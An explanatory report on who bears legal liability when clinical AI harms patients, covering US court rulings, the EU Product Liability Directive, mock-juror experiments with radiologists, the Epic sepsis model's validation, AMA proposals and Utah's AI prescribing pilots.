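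The rule is fair only if the warning reaches the doctor in a form she can use. "This system may make mistakes" gives her nothing to act on, and a detailed warning helps her little more if it is in a manual that only the hospital's buyers have read. Developers also have more difficulty than drug makers in keeping warnings accurate, because a model's errors can change with each update, while a drug's side effects stay much the same from year to year. The rule makes little sense for software that acts without a physician.

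Federal approval can also block a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to challenge the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims for devices that the agency cleared because they resembled an existing product, which is how most AI devices have reached the market. Developers of decision-support software that is exempt from device review also lack this defence.

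Hospitals can be liable in two ways. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if Parker is an employee and was negligent, the family can sue the hospital too. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors. If Parker is a contractor, the family would usually have to show that the hospital had presented her as one of its own doctors. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain its software.

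### What US courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, not all of them medical. One of the three groups of medical cases involved defective software for managing care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe wrongly that they had scheduled a medication. Another group involved software inside a device that failed or that staff set up incorrectly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a pump gave a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

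The leading case in the third group, which concerns advice, is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023). A heart-screening program gave a "normal" result for a young patient whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians accepted it, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the physicians to go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. It rejected the negligence claim against the developer because the software licence left final decisions to the physicians and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

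The patient was not a party to the licence, which was a contract between the developer and the clinic. Under the ruling, a developer can therefore reduce its duty to patients by writing in such a contract that the doctor decides. In the ruling's defence, the clause probably described the arrangement as everyone understood it, and a family doctor who gets a "normal" for a patient with that history has reason to look again. But the clause would protect the developer equally well if doctors had no practical way to spot the error. The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and courts elsewhere have allowed negligence claims against developers.

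Patients have struggled most when they could not identify a specific flaw in the software. They have to show how and why the output went wrong, not just that it was wrong. It is also hard to prove that a doctor should have known better, since a system can work well in most patients and badly in a few. Mello and Guha also found that courts appear not to distinguish AI from other software, so a court may later use a ruling about a scheduling program to decide a case about a neural network.

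Mello uses an invented case to illustrate the problem of causation. A hospital replaces its nurses' simple sepsis calculation with an AI tool that checks 60 factors every 15 minutes and predicts sepsis more accurately. One patient, Mr Park, already has unusual readings because of other illnesses and a recent operation. The tool gives no alert, and he dies. His family would have to show that he would have lived if somebody had acted differently. If they blame the hospital for switching to the tool, they have to show that the old method would have caught his sepsis, even though that method misses more patients overall.

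The small number of court decisions is weak evidence that AI causes few injuries. Most malpractice claims are settled without a judgment, and lawsuits over a new technology take time to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Leonard Berlin's figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT scans after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the head of an industry coalition says that, for now, healthcare providers remain the liable party in most states when a patient is harmed.

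### The European directive

European Union member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026, replacing one from 1985. US courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the new directive's definition includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a hospital's own computers or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to systems already in use by then.

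A patient who sues under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The rules on proof address the difficulty that has defeated many American plaintiffs. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

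Two other provisions would matter in a case like *Sampson*. A developer can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and that liability isn't reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A licence that left the final decision to the doctor would therefore be a weaker defence in Europe, though it might still affect how much safety people were entitled to expect.

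Disputes will probably centre on how safe people were entitled to expect the system to be. If a system catches 90% of cancers, as its developer stated, a missed cancer doesn't by itself show that the system is defective, because nobody was entitled to expect it to catch them all. A patient would have a better case if the system did much worse in people like her and the developer had kept quiet about it. The directive's preamble also says that information itself is not a product. A tool that recommends a dose for a particular patient seems to be software that has to be safe, while one that displays a page from a guideline seems more like a book. A conversational tool does both, and no court has yet had to decide where the line between product and information falls.

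The directive leaves claims against doctors to national law, which generally requires fault. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* reports that a radiologist in Romania is liable only if they caused the harm and were at fault. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. European patients may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the doctor, while in most of the United States the doctor is easier to sue.

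### What mock jurors decide

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have turned to hypothetical lawsuits. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to read about a radiologist being sued over a missed diagnosis. About half read about a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and the rest about a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, and so sided with the plaintiff.

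| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, participants sided with the plaintiff more often than when the radiologist had worked alone, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, they sided with the plaintiff less often than when the radiologist had worked alone, but only by six and two points, which could easily be chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing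 something AI has found could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place".

Participants may have been judging fairly, since a radiologist who received a correct warning had more reason to look closely than one who received none. Hindsight probably also played a part. Berlin, a radiologist, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If the software flagged the abnormality, jurors also have evidence that it was pointed out to the radiologist at the time.

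Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the reductions of about six and seven points could be due to chance. Participants may also have misread the error rate. If half of the flags are wrong, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed. Many doctors would consider that a very good reason to look again, yet the figure made participants more forgiving of the radiologist who dismissed the flag. They seem to have taken it as a sign that the software was unreliable, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely explain that it also meant the patient had an even chance of a bleed.

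An earlier experiment tested the four of the scholars' eight cases that end in harm. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had US adults read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story and rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts and have no lay jury in such cases.

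| What the doctor did before the patient came to harm | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected that advice and gave an unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

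Participants' ratings did not match the legal analysis, which predicts high scores for both decisions to give the usual dose and low scores for both decisions to give an unusual dose. In 2020, participants rated the doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice more favorably (5.09) than the one who rejected this advice and gave the usual dose (4.55), although the law as Price and colleagues described it exposes the first to liability and protects the second. In the later samples, the two scored about the same. Participants evidently gave credit both for usual care and for following the system.

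Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from using AI and could even encourage it. Their experiment can't quite show this, because no participants read about a doctor who had no AI. The ratings therefore can't distinguish whether following AI advice reduces a doctor's liability or rejecting it increases liability. Bernstein's study did include a radiologist who worked without AI, and its results suggest that most of the effect comes from increased liability for rejecting advice. The two studies describe different tasks, though, since choosing a dose is a deliberate decision and missing a bleed is an oversight.

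Participants in all of these experiments answered alone after reading a short text, while jurors in real trials hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. A judge may also end a case before the jury decides it. If nobody disputes that the doctor gave the usual dose and that this met the standard of care, she would probably win at that stage, whatever jurors might have thought of her for ignoring the software. The jury's reaction matters more when experts disagree about the standard, as they often do over a missed finding on a scan. Lawyers on both sides also negotiate settlements based on what a jury would likely do.

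Of the groups in these studies, the German physicians were the closest to real decision-makers, and they were the most lenient. But there were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals, and few may have had as much experience as a court-appointed expert.

### Why doctors may order extra tests

The experiments suggest that a radiologist can avoid legal trouble by ordering another test whenever the software flags something. Doctors call this *defensive medicine* when the purpose is to avoid a lawsuit rather than help the patient. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag risks liability, while following up a false one puts the patient through the anxiety and discomfort of another test, which patients or insurers pay for. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, as saying that the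 cost of disagreeing with AI has become "too high" for radiologists.

The number of extra tests could be large because most flags in a screening programme are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system flagged 116 people, of whom 98 were healthy. Suppose a radiologist correctly dismisses 90 of those 98 flags but also dismisses one real case. Testing everyone who was flagged would find that case but add 90 unnecessary tests. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how dangerous the disease and the test are, but a lawsuit would be about the missed patient.

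*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a plaintiff's lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist dismissed. It also cites a survey in which more than half of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British GPs, one expected that a patient would sue them "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". A doctor who declines tests that a patient's chatbot listed could be in much the same position as a radiologist who dismisses a flag.

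The experiments measured what jurors think, not whether doctors order more tests as a result, so that effect is only inferred from incentives. AI can also give doctors an incentive to order fewer tests. When AI had missed the bleed too and participants knew that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong, 34% sided with the plaintiff, compared with 56% when there was no AI. A doctor with an all-clear on file might therefore feel safe not ordering a scan that she would otherwise have ordered to protect herself. Since most patients in a screening programme get an all-clear, the total number of tests could fall.

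Reading the images a second time may protect radiologists from liability and cost less than another test. In an experiment that Bernstein's group published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about the same missed brain bleed, which AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so the second reading seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

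In the experiment, the radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed a view before seeing the flag, and jurors may have valued that independence more than the extra effort. Neither reading found the bleed, so jurors were lenient because of how the radiologist worked, not because the patient benefited. A hospital that introduced the software to get through more scans may not give its radiologists time to read each one twice.

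*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. For now, developers can still use contracts to keep liability with doctors. The Alabama licence did so for software that gave a one-word result. A physician who receives only the word "normal" can check it only by rereading the patient's history and test.

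## What can hospitals, developers and regulators take over from the clinician?

Much of the work that makes a program's advice safe takes place before or after the consultation and needs data, staff or powers that one clinician doesn't have. For example, a physician who sees only the word "normal" can't check how often that result is wrong, but the hospital that bought the program holds the records and can test it on last year's patients.

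| Task | Who is able to do it | What the clinician can add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a system | The hospital, if the developer discloses how it built and tested the system | Which decisions need help |
| Testing it on local patients | The hospital, or several small hospitals together | A judgement on unclear cases |
| Setting the alert threshold | The hospital, using the results of the test | How many alerts staff can act on |
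| Monitoring | The hospital for common errors, the developer or a regulator for rare ones | Reports of wrong advice |
| Correcting | The developer, though the hospital can change the threshold or switch the system off | An override for one patient |
| Investigating harm | The hospital and developer together, or a regulator | An account of what was on the screen and what she did |

### The Epic sepsis model

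The company Epic sells the record software that many American hospitals use. Its sepsis model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

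In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, it flagged 181, 22 of them correctly, and missed 44 with sepsis. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the correctly flagged stays, so an alert could have sped up treatment in at most one flagged stay in 38.

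Epic objected that the test was hypothetical and ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would not have helped much, because it only trades missed cases for false alerts. The area under the curve, which measures performance across all thresholds, was low.

Epic was in the best position to know about one weakness, because it had chosen the model's inputs, which included clinicians' orders for antibiotics. A doctor orders antibiotics when she already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in a test but is no use as a warning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the original model ranked patients about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture.

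Hospitals could have discovered the poor performance without knowing the model's inputs. The Michigan test used existing records, and any hospital with the model and a few analysts could have done the same. Each would have needed its own test, because the model's accuracy differed considerably among nine hospitals in one network (Lyons et al., 2023).

One doctor sees too few cases to judge the model from experience. It takes about 85 patients with sepsis to estimate, within ten percentage points, what share of cases the model catches. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that means nearly 1,300 hospital stays. A doctor who looks after 200 patients a year would need more than six years to see that many, and would have to record every sepsis case in which no alert appeared. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year has enough cases in less than two months.

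Epic revised the model in 2022. Casey Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The first two changes correct the developer's mistakes, but the third gives hospitals a new task, which a university hospital can manage more easily than a rural one with no data analysts.

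Local testing can have encouraging results. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, describes a sepsis tool that the Cleveland Clinic first tested thoroughly on its own patients and then kept monitoring. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the tool found 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts. These are the clinic's own figures, and they don't measure whether more patients survived. The chapter adds that hospitals more often rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, which then don't hold for their own patients, and deal with oversight only after patients have been affected.

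### The physicians' proposal

In late October 2026 the AMA, the largest association of US physicians, published an issue brief on who should be liable when clinical AI causes harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues in the brief that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. Tanner reports that the AMA bases its position on the principle that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or limit the harm.

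Under this principle, Epic would be responsible for the sepsis model's choice of inputs, the hospital for failing to test the model, and the doctor for ignoring a plainly ill patient. The principle works less well when two parties could have prevented the same harm. Epic and the hospital could both have found that the model missed two-thirds of cases, and each might say the other was better placed to do so.

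In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to put its position into effect. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants legal protection for physicians who used a product as intended, and wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

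The demand about compulsory products is the best justified, because the organisation that made a product compulsory could have tested it first. The AMA also gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to check this unless the screen lists the information the system used.

The words "as intended" could undo much of the protection for physicians. A developer can write in its instructions that the clinician must verify every recommendation. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it has not used the product as intended and loses the protection, even if nobody could verify 60 recommendations in a shift. To prevent this, a law would have to require that the intended use be practicable.

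The AMA has an interest in the outcome. In a document on the White House's AI action plan, it supports dividing liability appropriately in a way that "limits physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". This doesn't make its argument about control wrong, but patients have a separate interest in being able to claim compensation from someone. If legislators shielded physicians and let developers rely on licences like the one in the Alabama heart-screening case, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. Shielding physicians is therefore defensible only if developers and hospitals must also meet the AMA's demands.

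### Contracts that move the bill

In its October framework, the AMA also objects to vendors' *indemnification clauses*, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million.

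Vendors can reply that a hospital is an experienced buyer and may accept the clause in return for a lower price. This argument is fair for risks that the hospital controls, such as a badly chosen threshold, but poor for a flaw in the model, which the hospital can't correct. The developer can correct it, but under the clause no longer has to pay for the harm. Individual physicians usually have no say in the contract.

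A purchase contract can also make a system's advice safer. The hospital can demand results from testing the system on patients like its own, notice before each update, access to records of what the system displayed, and the right to suspend its use without a penalty. Such terms will matter more once the federal disclosure rule ends in late December. A large hospital group may get them, but a small practice will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

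### Who should watch the system?

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because many systems are a "black box" whose flaws are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

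The hospitals are right that they may be unable to find out why a system fails, but the Michigan researchers needed only scores and patient records to detect that one was failing. Developers often don't learn which patients later turned out to have sepsis unless hospitals tell them. Developers and regulators are better placed to find errors that are rare at any one hospital, because they can combine reports from many sites. AdvaMed reasonably wants monitoring to be in proportion to risk, but the developer usually makes the first estimate of that risk, and Epic's figures were too favourable.

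US regulators can't currently fill the whole gap. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it oversees only software that counts as a medical device, and hospitals began using the Epic model without its review. MMA (2026), a task-force report from the Minnesota Medical Association, adds that the Federal Trade Commission and the federal health department's civil rights office have some authority over AI, but too little to ensure that developers and hospitals use it properly. The report again comes from a physicians' association, though the limits it describes are those of existing law.

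The dispute is sharper over *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner of a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. He said the health systems he talks to are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, particularly because an agent could act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' private information. Tanner's article gives only Anderson's account, so it doesn't show what the AI companies have offered or refused.

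Responsibility for an agent is hard to separate from control over it. A hospital that decides which records an agent may open and which actions it may take can prevent some harms, whatever model the agent uses. If the developer keeps those controls, or can change the agent's behaviour overnight with an update, the hospital would be responsible for behaviour it can't control.

### Prescriptions that hardly anyone reviews

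Utah is testing systems that do more than advise. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

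The physician's role differs across these stages. In the first, if she has time to look and enough information about the patient, she can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it, so she has the kind of control that blame requires. In the second, she can only correct a mistake afterwards, though for a cream that irritates the skin, a phone call two days later may be soon enough. In the third, she never sees most of the prescriptions.

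The table shows her chance of finding at least one wrong prescription, assuming she recognises every error she sees. The weekly sample of 20 is an invented figure.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 patients | In one weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 88% |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Over 99% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

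The early stages are good at finding frequent errors but can easily miss one that affects one patient in 1,000, even if it is serious. A small weekly sample can also miss a sudden deterioration. If the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50 after an update, a sample of 20 would contain no errors in two weeks out of three.

A reviewer who checks only a sample of prescriptions can't fairly be blamed for one she never saw. She can be responsible for reviewing her sample carefully, noticing when errors become more frequent, and reporting them. Whoever chose the sample size is responsible for what it was bound to miss. Someone must also have the power to suspend the system, and should decide beforehand how many errors would justify doing so, because otherwise the review protects few patients even though the reviewer's signature reassures them.

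Her review is also limited to what the patient told the software. If a patient was never asked about pregnancy, or a rash that looked like acne was something else, the prescription may still seem sensible on file. Following up some of the patients would detect errors that rereading their prescriptions can't.

Doctronic, another company, is testing AI-assisted renewals of existing prescriptions in Utah. Becker's reports that AI is allowed to renew nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions in the state. A renewal can be unsafe if the patient has changed since the drug was first prescribed, even though the task seems easier because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Her kidneys may have weakened, or she may have started another medicine, and continuing some blood-pressure drugs then could harm her far more than the wrong acne cream would. The number of prescriptions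 a physician should check therefore depends on how much harm an undetected error could do, as well as on how often the software makes errors.

Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks the insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept part of the liability for partly autonomous systems. One policy is weak evidence of a trend, and a company can insure itself against claims while still denying fault. But insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will receive any compensation a court awards. An insurer that expects to pay claims also has a reason to ask for error rates and to charge more when they rise, which gives the developer a financial reason to monitor its system.

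Tanner reports no results from Doctronic's pilot, and Nolla's is only two months old. Bruce (2026) describes a separate AMA framework, from October 2026, under which AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence. A schedule based only on the number of patients doesn't meet that standard, because the 501st patient would get less oversight even if the first 500 prescriptions had gone badly. To meet it, Utah would have to make each reduction in oversight depend on the error rate and patient outcomes in the previous stage.
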